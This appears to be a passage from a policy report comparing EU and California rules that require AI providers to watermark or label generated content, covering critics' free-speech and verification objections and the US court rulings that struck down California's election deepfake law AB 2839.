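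Satire is the clearest example of harmless speech that a required label can burden. Parody works by imitating its target, and a notice explaining the joke can spoil it. Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar at the think tank The Future of Free Speech, told the journalist Ashley Belanger that a compelled disclosure "really does change the character of something like parody". Adam Schulman, one of Kohls's lawyers, says in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Free Speech Victory* (2025) that California may run its own information campaigns but may not make humorists "paste the state's disclaimer on the top of their jokes". This argument is much weaker against a hidden mark, which doesn't change what the audience sees unless a platform turns the mark into a visible label.

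Any satire will fool some readers. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website that sued alongside Kohls, describes itself as "Fake news you can trust", yet Donald Trump once shared one of its articles as real news. USA Today consulted fifteen sources before declaring that a Bee story about a court overturning Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's death was satire. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the legal test should be what a reasonable reader would understand, not whether anyone was fooled. Supporters of labels could cite the same two episodes as evidence in favor of labelling.

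FIRE also predicts that mandatory marks could make deception worse. Once people expect AI content to carry a disclosure, they will tend to believe whatever lacks one. A fraudster who uses a foreign tool, or makes a realistic fake without AI, will then seem more credible, while an honest illustrator's work will seem suspect. Becker has a similar fear about visible labels, though he thinks better-designed marks can avoid the problem.

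Disability Rights California warned that people with ALS or cerebral palsy may speak through an AI voice, and that a mark on the recording could misdescribe their own words as synthetic and reveal a disability. It did not oppose SB 1000 but asked for an exemption for assistive audio. Becker feared that people would exploit an exemption to deceive others, so he amended the bill to require the mark to state whether the system is designed primarily as assistive technology. That corrects the misdescription, but it could make the disability more obvious to anyone who reads the mark.

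Goldman, a legal scholar, doubts that restricting the supply of false political content addresses its cause. He writes that many voters want to see such content, and that a law against making it does nothing to reduce this demand. He would rather strengthen institutions against politicians who use the law for partisan ends.

The critics' arguments do not rule out new legislation. Kosseff thinks a narrow law on deepfakes that mislead people about how to vote could be constitutional, and FIRE accepts narrow rules where existing law leaves a real gap. In February 2024, fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students circulated at a California middle school. The California Legislature's analysts cite this incident in support of marking, but it arguably fits the critics' approach better. A mark saying that AI made the pictures would have done little for those children, whereas a law against making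 or sharing intimate images without consent covers the act itself.

### Checking that marks work

A duty to mark is of little use if nobody can tell whether companies fulfil it. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), three computer scientists from Case Western Reserve University, wrote about this problem in *Watermarks Without Verification* a month after Article 50 took effect. Their main example is Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark all the text it generated, and that users could not switch the watermark off.

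Thousands of people joined the online argument that followed, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Critics complained that the watermark would spoil the output, especially computer code, and that it might secretly identify them. Some called it useless because anyone could remove it, while others contradicted them by calling it sinister because it was impossible to remove. Anthropic answered that the watermark did not affect quality, contained no identifying information, and would survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

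Nemecek and colleagues find the company's assurances broadly consistent with published research. But that research tested the general method on open-weight models, and Anthropic has not published the settings it uses in Claude. Outsiders cannot compare Claude's text with and without the watermark, or see how strongly the company applies it or whether it leaves some kinds of text unmarked. Code offers few choices between equally good words, so a watermark in code is weak and a company has reason to turn it off. A provider could therefore have a general policy of marking its output but leave much of it unmarked, and a regulator would have no independent way to find out.

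Outsiders would find it even harder to check how a company handles the secret key that determines which words the system favours. A company that gave each customer a separate key could trace a passage to a customer by trying one key after another, even though the passage itself would contain no name or number. Outsiders could not test whether customers have separate keys or share one, so neither critics who suspect surveillance nor a company that does none can prove their case.

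The company also sets the score at which the detector counts a passage as AI-generated, and decides who may run the test. It settles disputes about the result too, so someone whose own writing is wrongly flagged can appeal only to the company.

The paper proposes five remedies:

- Providers release matching samples of output with and without the watermark, together with a detector that reports a score instead of a bare yes or no.
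- Providers disclose their settings, including any threshold below which they leave predictable text unmarked and the share of output that falls below it.
- Accredited auditors examine how providers manage their keys, and published rules govern access to detectors, error rates and appeals.
- Everyone uses the same test protocol and reports results separately for each language and type of content.
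- Providers agree on a common interface, so that a person can submit one text to every company's detector.

A provider could release the samples and settings without anyone's help. It can produce the samples just by running its model with the watermark off, so Nemecek and colleagues attribute their absence to a decision rather than a technical limit. Audits, a common protocol and a shared interface need institutions that don't yet exist. Roughly 190 organisations have signed the EU's Code, which commits them to offer detection but, according to the paper, specifies none of these safeguards. The AI Act lets the Commission impose common rules if a code proves inadequate, but the Commission has already assessed this one as adequate, so it is unlikely to use that power soon.

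The three expect that without such checks, marking will become a "compliance ritual", in which companies add marks because the law requires it and the public has no reason to trust the marks. Their complaint is about text watermarks and applies less to signed metadata, which outsiders can check themselves.

Industry groups start from a similar premise but reach a different conclusion. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics companies, opposed California's 2025 extension, arguing that legislators were acting before compliance tools were widely available or even fully developed. It wanted the law to wait for industry standards, whereas Nemecek and colleagues accept the duty and want independent tests added to it.

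### Sparing open models and signing real content

From January 2027, a website that offers the code or weights of generative AI systems for download in California must not knowingly provide a system that fails to add the disclosures the state requires, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The policy writer Dean Ball criticises this rule in Hyperdimensional's *Turning a Blind Eye*, arguing that it makes sites such as Hugging Face, the best-known library of open-weight models, enforce a law that legislators wrote for others. A site that hosts other people's models would have to find out how each one marks its output.

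Ball also points out that California's million-user threshold leaves "user" undefined. The operator of a hosted service can count its visitors, but the developer of an open-weight model may know how many times people downloaded it and still not know how many people use it. One download might serve a large company, and another might never be opened. Ball expects the state to enforce the rule rarely and unpredictably, which leaves every developer at risk.

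The alternative is to regulate the people who use a model or distribute what it makes. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, supported SB 1000's emphasis on hidden marks but objected that the bill made model developers police their customers. TechNet argued that a developer supplying other businesses does not know, control or intend the particular content they produce, so business licensees should answer for their own compliance. TechNet was discussing commercial licences, but its reasoning applies more strongly to open weights, since the developer may have no contract with the people who download them and may not know who they are. Ball reluctantly counts a duty on large platforms to show provenance data among the "reasonable-enough" parts of the law.

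This approach also suits people who doubt that AI created the problem. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told the journalist Julia Angwin, in *AI Watermarking Is Not Going to Save Us*, that people have long been able to fake images and that AI modifies this older threat by lowering the skill needed to deceive. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology think tank, says mandatory labelling is neither reasonable nor effective and wants policymakers to build trust in digital content as a whole instead of singling out AI output.

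One way to build that trust is to sign authentic content. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, considers signing camera images "more workable" than watermarking AI images because of the incentives involved. A newspaper that publishes a real photograph wants to keep the camera's signature, which helps readers trust the picture, while someone who passes off a generated picture as a photograph wants to remove the AI mark. EFF adds that a government running a disinformation campaign can build its own AI and is unlikely to watermark the results.

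Signed photographs can also expose deceptions that involve no AI. During the George Floyd protests of 2020, people shared old videos of explosions in other countries as if they were current, according to the Politico article that the California Legislature's analysts quote. An AI mark would not have helped, because the videos were real. A signed record of when they were filmed could have shown that they were old. Such a record would also help a witness whose genuine recording someone dismisses as a deepfake.

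Ball also argues that if machines eventually make most content, it will be more productive to label the smaller amount that people make. Provenance businesses agree at least that signing is valuable. Adobe, a founder of C2PA, urges companies to adopt the group's standard under the EU's code on disinformation. Truepic, which sells authentication technology, backed California's 2025 law requiring cameras and phones to add provenance data from 2028.

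Few people hold this view in full. Consumer Reports wants both marks on AI output and signatures on photographs. Ball supports letting camera owners mark their pictures if they choose, but opposes California's mandate, which covers anything that records sound or images and so burdens small hardware companies. EFF warns that signing is "fiendishly complicated" because every program that edits a photograph has to preserve the chain of signatures. It also warns that most cameras will never produce signatures.

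### The points in dispute

Whether a marking duty is lawful depends partly on where the provider is. FIRE's objection rests on the US Constitution, so Article 50 would remain in force even if FIRE won completely in American courts. Within the United States, the dispute is over what kind of statement a mark is. FIRE accepts that the government may require sellers to disclose plain facts, such as the country that meat came from, to prevent consumer deception, but denies that this exception covers AI content in general. Becker's "nutrition list" places marks among these plain factual disclosures.

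Marking at the source also relies on platforms to read the marks and show them to people. Becker expects platforms to start doing this in January 2027, when California's rules for large platforms take effect. Goldman argues that a federal statute, Section 230, protects platforms from any legal remedy over what their users post. He was writing about AB 2655, a 2024 California law that required platforms to remove election deepfakes on request. Displaying information already in a file demands less of a platform than deleting the file, and Section 230 may not protect platforms from a duty to display it.

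The dispute over detection concerns access as well as accuracy. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, rated the most popular disclosure methods only "Low" or "Fair". EFF describes a dilemma that would remain even with better methods. If anyone can use a detector, a deceiver can keep editing a picture until the detector finds nothing. If the company keeps the detector to itself, people must give the company any private messages they want checked, and platforms cannot easily scan every post. Nemecek and colleagues suggest a compromise in which accredited organisations get detailed scores, and also mention watermarks that anyone can verify but only the provider can create.

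The Commission predicts that labels will make people harder to deceive, which conflicts with FIRE's prediction and partly with Becker's. Researchers can test these predictions by showing people labelled and unlabelled content.

The camps disagree most about open-weight models, because these models determine how much a marking mandate can cover. Researchers have built watermarks into the weights of open text models, and these watermarks survived some editing of the output, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks*. But the article also notes that people can still distribute open models that add no watermark. If such models remain good and easy to find, anyone determined to deceive can use one, and the mandate will mostly mark content from people who had no reason to hide that they used AI.

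## How the European Union and California rewrote the duty for AI providers

The marking duties that divide these camps rest mainly on two texts, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and the California AI Transparency Act. Both keep the central device of the deepfake laws, a statement that content is artificial, but drop the conditions about malice, protected candidates and election windows, which a provider could not apply. They differ on visible labels. The EU requires professional users who publish deepfakes to label them visibly, whereas California first required providers to offer their users a visible label, then dropped that requirement in September 2026.

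### The two duties in Article 50

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The duty does not depend on a purpose or a victim, so a regulator examining a system's output does not need the evidence about state of mind that a plaintiff needed under AB 2839. Providers outside the EU must also comply if people use the output there. The European Commission's Guidelines exempt a foreign system if nobody offers it in the EU and its output arrives there only by an unforeseeable route.

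Providers must both mark content and supply a means of detecting the mark, so a provider that marks every picture but gives nobody a detector breaks the rule. Article 50(5) adds that people must receive the information no later than their first exposure to the content, which seems impossible for a mark that nobody can see. The European Commission gets around this by defining first exposure as the moment when a person who wants to check the content opens the detector. That makes the provision workable, but someone who suspects nothing never opens the detector.

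Article 50(4), which requires deployers to label deepfakes, is closer to the older statutes because it keeps the test of false appearance, but it is much broader. Under AB 2839 a plaintiff had to prove malice, whereas a European deployer must label a clip that would pass for real even without meaning to fool anyone. AB 2839 also relied on what a reasonable person would believe. The European Commission rejects an average-viewer test and tells deployers to consider everyone they can foresee watching, including children and elderly people. A clip that would fool only children or elderly people may count as a deepfake.

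The older laws protected candidates, officials and voting equipment. Article 50(4) covers people, objects, places, entities and events, which the Commission reads to include anything that could plausibly exist. The duty covers a realistic face that belongs to nobody, and a generated picture on a package that misleads shoppers by making the product look better than it is. It does not cover a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or mice debating cheese in an advertisement. It applies regardless of whether the content is harmful or an election is near.

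The EU labelling duty can also apply to deployers outside the EU. The European Commission treats posting a deepfake on the open internet as a sign that the deployer foresees its use in the EU. On that reading, a campaign in New York that posts a deepfake of a governor could have to label it under EU law, although a European regulator seems very unlikely to pursue the case.

Article 50(4) extends labelling to written text, which the US statutes on election deepfakes left out. A deployer must label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as a news site's summary of a town council decision or a weather service's storm warning. No label is required if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission expects reviewers at least to check the facts, not just the spelling. If AI substantively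 rewrites the text after the editor signs off, the duty applies again. Unlike AB 2839's exemption for news organisations, this exception requires no notice to the audience. It relies on a publisher whom readers can identify and hold to account.

### Satire and private posts

Article 50(4) burdens satire far less than AB 2839 did. If a deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" work, the deployer must still disclose it, but only in a way that does not hamper the work's display or enjoyment. AB 2839's required label would have filled the whole frame of Christopher Kohls's Harris parody. Under Article 50(4), he could have argued that a much smaller notice was enough.

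The word "evidently" limits the lighter rule. The European Commission interprets the categories strictly and does not apply the rule to content whose nature may be unclear to the audience. Irony, exaggeration and a setting known for comedy all help a deployer show that content qualifies. If a clip both informs and entertains, its informative side takes precedence and the ordinary label applies. Deadpan parody that many viewers take for real therefore probably needs the ordinary label, unlike broad, obvious satire.

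The exemption for people who post deepfakes in a personal capacity removes far more content from the labelling duty. The European Commission's final Guidelines, issued on 20 July 2026 after consultation on a draft, limit it to activity that is both personal and non-professional. Anyone who regularly earns money from the activity is acting professionally, so a video blogger with advertising income must label a deepfake that someone posting it as a hobby could leave unlabelled.

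Whether the exemption covers an election clip depends on who is behind it. People who act on behalf of a professional deployer fall under that deployer's duty, so a volunteer who makes a deepfake on a party's instructions should still be covered. A supporter who makes the same clip independently does not have to label it under Article 50(4), however many people watch it. AB 2839 would have applied to that supporter if they had acted with malice. The exemption does not change the provider's duty. In the Commission's example, the provider must mark the deepfakes on a family's Christmas card even though the family does not have to label them.

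### Four tests for marks and detectors

A court can judge a caption by looking at the screen. Article 50(2) requires more of a marking system, which must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. The European Commission defines the four tests roughly as follows:

- An effective system lets people find out that content came from AI.
- A reliable system correctly separates the provider's output from other content under normal conditions, across all the kinds of content that the provider's system makes.
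- A robust system still does so after common alterations, such as compression, and after deliberate attacks.
- An interoperable system works with other companies' systems, so that detection does not depend on which marking technique a provider chose.

Providers must meet these tests only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission treats feasibility as an objective standard. No provider has to invent a technique or use one not yet on the market, but a small budget does not excuse a start-up. The state of the art means accepted good practice, which may lag behind the latest research, and providers must keep up as it changes. Cost can justify a weaker solution in narrow cases. For example, a car's navigation system may rely on metadata alone if its output cannot leave the vehicle.

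The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation. Until it does, providers and regulators will probably argue most about the phrase "technically feasible", because it determines how much a provider must do about a mark that a determined user can remove.

### What providers need not mark

Article 50(2) itself exempts systems that assist with standard editing, systems that do not substantially alter what the user supplied, and uses that the law authorises for fighting crime. The European Commission also excludes several kinds of output that, in its view, have little to do with deceiving people:

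- source code, including the comments inside it
- very short outputs, such as single words, image captions and the text on buttons
- messages between machines that no human sees
- intermediate material in film, game or advertising production, although the final product needs a mark
- strictly technical material that stays inside a company, under conditions that prevent it from leaking out

At least on the Commission's reading, the EU does not require providers to watermark source code, which addresses one complaint about Anthropic's text watermark.

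Standard editing is harder to define, and the EU and California have chosen different methods. The EU's test is much the same as the one in AB 2839, which excluded edits that leave a recording's meaning unchanged. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, a provider does not have to mark a photograph after its system removes red-eye, reduces noise or blurs faces. The provider must mark an AI summary but not an AI translation. It must also mark a photograph if removing a person changes what the picture conveys.

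California now exempts a fixed list of "minor modifications" from its marking duty, including cropping and any change to brightness or colour, according to the text of the amended Act published by CalMatters (2026). Software can apply this list without interpreting the picture, which suits a provider that handles millions of files. But the exemptions apply even when an edit changes what the picture conveys. A user could ask a system to darken a candidate's skin, or to crop a weapon out of a photograph, and on a literal reading the result would need no mark in California. The Commission includes altered skin colour and extreme darkening among the changes that require a mark. CITED had told Californian legislators that the definition needed more work.

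### The Code of Practice

The Code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026, turns the four tests into engineering tasks. It pairs signed metadata with a watermark for images, audio and video, and for text in files such as PDFs. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough.

Most social media posts and text messages fall below the Code's minimum of 200 tokens (about 150 English words), so much of the AI text that might mislead a voter will carry no mark. The drafters expect this minimum to fall as methods improve. They also allow a company to use different techniques, or even a single one, if it can prove to the regulator that the result is at least as good.

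Signatories must provide free detectors for every kind of mark they use, and the general public must have access to the detector for any content it may see. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil-society groups always have free and unlimited access. Text is again an exception, because text watermarks give less reliable results. For now, a provider may restrict its text detector to verified experts, which could leave an ordinary voter unable to check a suspicious political essay.

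Two further rules protect the person who runs a check. The European Commission's Code obliges providers to delete submitted content as soon as the detector has finished, which partly addresses the EFF's worry about handing private messages to AI companies. The user can also download a signed copy of the result, with a time stamp and a hash of the content, which could help someone who later needs to show the result to a platform or a court.

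Under the Code, marks should survive treatment such as recompression, screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, and printing and rescanning. Signatories must also test their marks against attempts to remove or forge them. However, the European Commission sets no maximum error rate, and companies may report results from internal tests until recognised benchmarks exist. Because companies can design the tests of their own marks, much of the gap that Nemecek and colleagues criticise remains.

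Shared standards exist for signed metadata but not yet for watermarks, so someone with a suspicious video may have to try one company's detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt at least one interoperability measure. They can support a common interface through which one tool queries many detectors, embed a public "signpost" that directs software to the right detector, join a shared detector, or find a comparable solution. The common interface resembles one that Nemecek and colleagues recommend, so their claim that the Code specified none of their safeguards is slightly unfair on this point, although signatories may choose a different option.

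The European Commission's Code also commits signatories to preserve metadata marks they find in files that users upload, and not to market tools for defeating marks. Signatories must forbid users from removing metadata marks, but the drafters concede that nobody can guarantee compliance once content has been passed on.

The half of the Code that covers deployers uses a symbol where AB 2839 prescribed sentences. The label's main visual element must be the capital letters "AI", and the Commission offers a free icon. Deployers choose the size and colour, as long as people can notice and read the label. It must stay on screen long enough for viewers to see it, whereas AB 2839 required a label for the whole video. An audio deepfake needs a short spoken notice at the start. The symbol discloses that AI was used, and deployers may add whether AI generated or modified the content and what it changed,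 such as a face. A Californian label that called a video "manipulated" was meant to tell people whether the content was trustworthy, but the Code's drafters say their label is not.

Signing the Code gives a company less protection than a label gave speakers under California's 2019 election law, because adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Regulators will focus on whether signatories have carried out the Code's measures, and may take this into account when setting fines. The European Commission suggests that companies that have not signed compare their own methods with the Code measure by measure.

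### Dates, fines and signatories in the EU

An amendment known as the AI Omnibus gave providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to add marks and detectors, but it gave deployers no extension. According to the European Commission, deepfakes generated before 2 August need no label, but text generated before that date needs one if the deployer publishes it afterwards. A company could therefore keep using an unlabelled deepfake it made in July, although the Commission encourages it to add a label.

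A provider or deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, including the best-known chatbots. Anyone who believes a company has broken the rules can complain to a regulator, which may then act, but this is a poor substitute for the quick court orders that candidates can seek under many US deepfake laws.

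The European Commission's summary of Article 50 describes these penalties but reports no case of anyone paying one. Most of the popular generators were on the market before August, so regulators could not enforce the marking duty against them until 2 December.

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, up from about 190 at the end of July. The European Commission counts 103 signatures for the providers' half and 219 for the deployers' half, so 56 organisations signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with firms that only sell marking or detection tools. Midjourney, known for its image generator, and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, are not on the list but must still obey Article 50. The deployers include advertising agencies, news sites, an airline and the National Bank of Romania, but no recognisable political party,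 so the organisations that most concerned the lawmakers who wrote election deepfake laws have largely not signed.

### California's first version

California's original law, SB 942 of 2024, was closer in one respect to the older labelling statutes than the EU's marking duty is, because it provided for a label that people could see or hear. It required large providers to offer users the option of adding this label, called a manifest disclosure, to images, video and audio. The label had to be clear and conspicuous and, where technically feasible, "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Since adding it was optional, anyone who wanted to deceive could leave it off.

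The latent disclosure, or hidden mark, was compulsory and had to convey the provider's name, the name and version of the system, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. The EU's Code requires only a statement that AI generated or manipulated the content, and encourages providers to add the other details.

A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed the Act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms. The Act applied in its original form for only eight weeks, until Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000 (chapter 861 of the 2026 statutes) on 30 September. SB 1000 took effect immediately.

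### What SB 1000 changed

SB 1000 abolished the visible-label option. Becker worried about how people would treat unlabelled pictures, and the legislature gave a second reason in its findings, that "conflicting manifest and latent provenance information" damages trust in both the content and the people it shows, according to the text published by CalMatters. Such a conflict could arise if someone pasted an "AI" caption onto a real photograph, or cropped the caption out of a fake one while the hidden mark survived. The findings do not cover how often this happens.

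By contrast, the EU's Code encourages providers to include this feature, a button that adds a visible label, because European deployers need such a label to comply with Article 50(4). The button had less legal purpose in California, which has no general labelling duty for deployers. It would still have been useful to political committees, which must label their AI-made advertisements under AB 2355 and now have no right to expect the tool from their provider.

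SB 1000 also removed the threshold of one million users. The Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). CITED supported the change because it wanted every maker of such systems to be responsible for hidden marks. The California Legislature's analysts had described the spread of cheap apps that turn photographs of clothed classmates into nude images, and a small app of this kind could have stayed below the old threshold. The wider coverage makes the Act harder to enforce, because officials no longer have a short list of large companies to monitor.

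SB 1000 renamed the free "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because the tool reads disclosures a provider has embedded and cannot detect whether unmarked content is AI-generated. Providers may now send users to a suitable third-party tool, which should help the small companies that the Act newly covers. They may also restrict access to prevent misuse. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed the shift from "passive detection to active and embedded disclosure" in a letter that the California Legislature quotes.

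Technical problems influenced other changes. The California Legislature's analysts warned that a person could run a real photograph through a generator and get it back unchanged except for a watermark labelling it as AI content. SB 1000 now requires the mark to state whether the system created or altered the content. People can still do this, but a photograph marked "altered" is at least not labelled as entirely synthetic.

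Becker also worried that marks in unusual formats might never reach viewers, because large platforms only have to read provenance data that follows widely adopted standards. SB 1000 therefore requires marks to comply with or be compatible with recognised industry standards. Like Article 50(2), it limits the marking duty to what is "technically feasible", but it drops SB 942's further qualification that the details were required only where "reasonable".

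Two exemptions changed late in the process. SB 942 had exempted services that offer only video games, television, streaming, films or interactive experiences that users do not generate. The June version of SB 1000 kept this exemption, but Morrison Foerster reports that the enacted law limits it to video games. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology are exempt until January 2029, when their marks must start to identify them as assistive technology. This covers disabled people who speak through an AI voice, but Disability Rights California wanted a lasting exemption for them. The EU exempts such speech without a time limit, on the ground that the technology does not change the meaning of what the person says.

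Only the state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue under the Act, whereas AB 2839 gave that right to anyone who received a deceptive clip. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A provider that left its output unmarked for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which could ruin a hobbyist but is a small sum for a company the size of Google. The penalty for falsely presenting a system as assistive technology is $50,000 a day. SB 1000 also ended any pending suit over conduct that the amended Act allows, such as failing to offer a label option.

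California has added marking requirements while continuing to punish harmful uses, the approach that groups such as FIRE prefer. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists, among the measures he signed that day, a ban on deleting digital watermarks and stronger civil and criminal laws against deepfake impersonation.

### The federal government

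California has legislated despite some resistance from Washington. In September 2025, Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported that the Trump administration and key Republicans wanted a pause on state AI laws. A year later, WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) described a "growing tension at the heart of U.S. AI governance". Newsom signed SB 1000 anyway, and on 1 October Morrison Foerster advised businesses to revisit their compliance measures. In August, Senator Josh Becker had spoken of acting "in the absence of federal leadership", according to his office. If Congress overrode the Act, large providers would still have to mark content for the European market, but they could stop marking it for Americans.

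### Old elements and their counterparts

The table compares typical features of the older deepfake and election laws with the rules in force in December 2026.

| Element | Older deepfake and election laws | European Union | California after SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The person who makes or distributes the clip | Provider marks; professional deployer labels | Provider marks |
| Trigger | Deceptive content, often with likely harm | AI origin for marks; false appearance for deepfake labels | AI origin |
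| State of mind | Usually knowledge, malice or intent | None | None for marking |
| Protected subject | Mostly candidates, sometimes officials and voting equipment | No particular subject for marks; realistic people, things, places and events for deepfake labels | No particular subject |
| Period | Usually an election window | All year | All year |
| Written text | Rarely covered | Covered, with exceptions | Not covered |
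| Minor edits | Exempt if the meaning stays the same | Much the same test | Fixed list of exempt edits |
| Satire | Often exempt, sometimes only with a label | Marked as usual; lighter label if evidently satirical | Marked as usual |
| Visible label | Compulsory, or a defence for the speaker | Compulsory for deployers' deepfakes and some text | Providers no longer have to offer one |
| Who enforces | Prosecutors, candidates and sometimes voters | Regulators, on their own initiative or after a complaint | Attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel |
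| Penalty | Court orders, damages, fines or prison | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation per day |

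## Compelled labels and free speech in United States courts

The First Amendment restricts laws that compel speech as well as laws that suppress it. A federal judge relied on both restrictions when he struck down AB 2839 in August 2025, and other judges have since ruled in disputes over deepfake laws in Minnesota and Montana. Those laws apply to people who distribute election material. By early December 2026 nobody appeared to have challenged the California AI Transparency Act in court, so no judge had decided whether the same objections hold when an AI company must add a hidden mark to everything its system makes.

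### Tests for laws that compel speech

Whether a marking duty survives a First Amendment challenge depends largely on which test the court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that strict scrutiny is the default for laws that regulate speech because of its content. The government must show that such a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass. A law that requires a particular statement usually counts as content-based because it dictates what the speaker says. A marking duty could therefore face strict scrutiny even though it favours no political side.

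Courts are more lenient toward laws that regulate commercial speech, which includes advertising and, on some readings, other statements that a business makes for economic reasons. Under the Supreme Court's 1980 *Central Hudson* test, the government needs only a substantial interest, but the law must directly advance that interest and go no further than necessary.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require the advertisement to mention that those clients could still owe court costs. A state may compel such a disclosure if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably relates to a substantial government interest and is not unduly burdensome. Courts have applied *Zauderer* to cigarette warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat, and most disclosure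 laws survive it.

The Supreme Court limited *Zauderer* in 2018 in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates (NIFLA) v. Becerra*. California had required notices from crisis pregnancy centres, which encourage women not to have abortions. Licensed centres had to tell clients about state-funded services that included abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to that notice because abortion is a controversial topic and the centres did not provide the services themselves. Unlicensed centres had to disclose the plain fact that they had no licence, but the Court found even this too burdensome. For example, a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed 29 more words from the government, in as many as 13 languages.

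The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has applied these limits widely. In 2019 it upheld a city's warning that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. But later panels rejected cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk. In 2024 the court blocked a law that made social media companies report how they handle topics such as hate speech and misinformation, because it decided that those reports were not commercial speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are more wary of disclosures that present a product as harmful than of those that explain how it works. If they are right, a mark recording which system made a picture should fare better in court than a label calling the picture "manipulated".

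### The Harris parody and the first injunction

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY". The video resembled one of Harris's campaign advertisements, but an AI-generated imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Two days later Governor Gavin Newsom wrote on X that manipulating a voice in such an "ad" should be illegal. He signed AB 2839 on 17 September. Kohls's lawyers sued minutes later, according to their account in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

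The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) blocked almost all of AB 2839 on 2 October, about five weeks before the presidential election. Kohls had challenged the law "on its face", so Judge John Mendez had to decide whether its unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. California argued that the Constitution does not protect knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm. Mendez replied that the Supreme Court has protected even deliberate lies about the government, and that AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm to vague interests such as a candidate's "electoral prospects". On his reading, the law could apply to AI-generated estimates of voter turnout.

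The video may have been legal under AB 2839. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, told The Washington Times (2024) that a reasonable viewer would recognise it as parody, so it was not "materially deceptive". But California's lawyers could not say whether it broke the law, and Mendez later cited this as a sign that the statute was too vague.

In 2024 he wrote that labelling requirements, "if narrowly tailored enough, could pass constitutional muster". He objected to the size of AB 2839's label, which made Kohls's video "almost unviewable". Goldman notes that the injunction left in place the rule requiring a spoken disclosure in audio-only content. A legislator who read the order could reasonably have concluded that a smaller label would survive.

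### The August 2025 judgment

California did not appeal the injunction. The Babylon Bee and another online humorist, Kelly Chang Rickert, joined the case, and on 29 August 2025 Mendez ruled for all three plaintiffs. *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) contains a much fuller analysis than the first order.

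Mendez found that AB 2839 discriminated by content because it applied only to certain subjects, such as candidates and voting machines. It also discriminated by viewpoint because it did not cover fakes that flattered a candidate or built false confidence in an election, and by speaker because it gave candidates and broadcasters exemptions that other speakers lacked.

California compared the law to long-accepted rules against defamation and fraud, but Mendez agreed with Kohls's lawyers that AB 2839 did not require the proof of harm that those rules do. He objected most strongly to letting any recipient sue. In his view, this made almost anyone a potential "censorship czar" and invited malicious lawsuits against legitimate speech.

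Both sides agreed that the law had to survive at least strict scrutiny. Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest. The evidence included the robocalls before New Hampshire's 2024 primary in which a voice resembling President Biden's told people not to vote, and testimony from the state's expert that deepfakes can influence voters' choices and trust. The law failed because California had not shown that gentler measures would be inadequate. Mendez suggested several:

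- enforcing existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright
- prohibiting only demonstrable falsehoods about the time, place or manner of voting
- allowing only candidates who had actually suffered harm to sue
- paying for public education about AI
- relying on fact-checking, including Community Notes, the system through which X users add context to posts

The state's expert warned that political deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert replied that Community Notes and the chatbot Grok were already working on a large scale. Strict scrutiny required California to prove that these tools would fail, so Mendez did not need to find that they worked as well as a ban.

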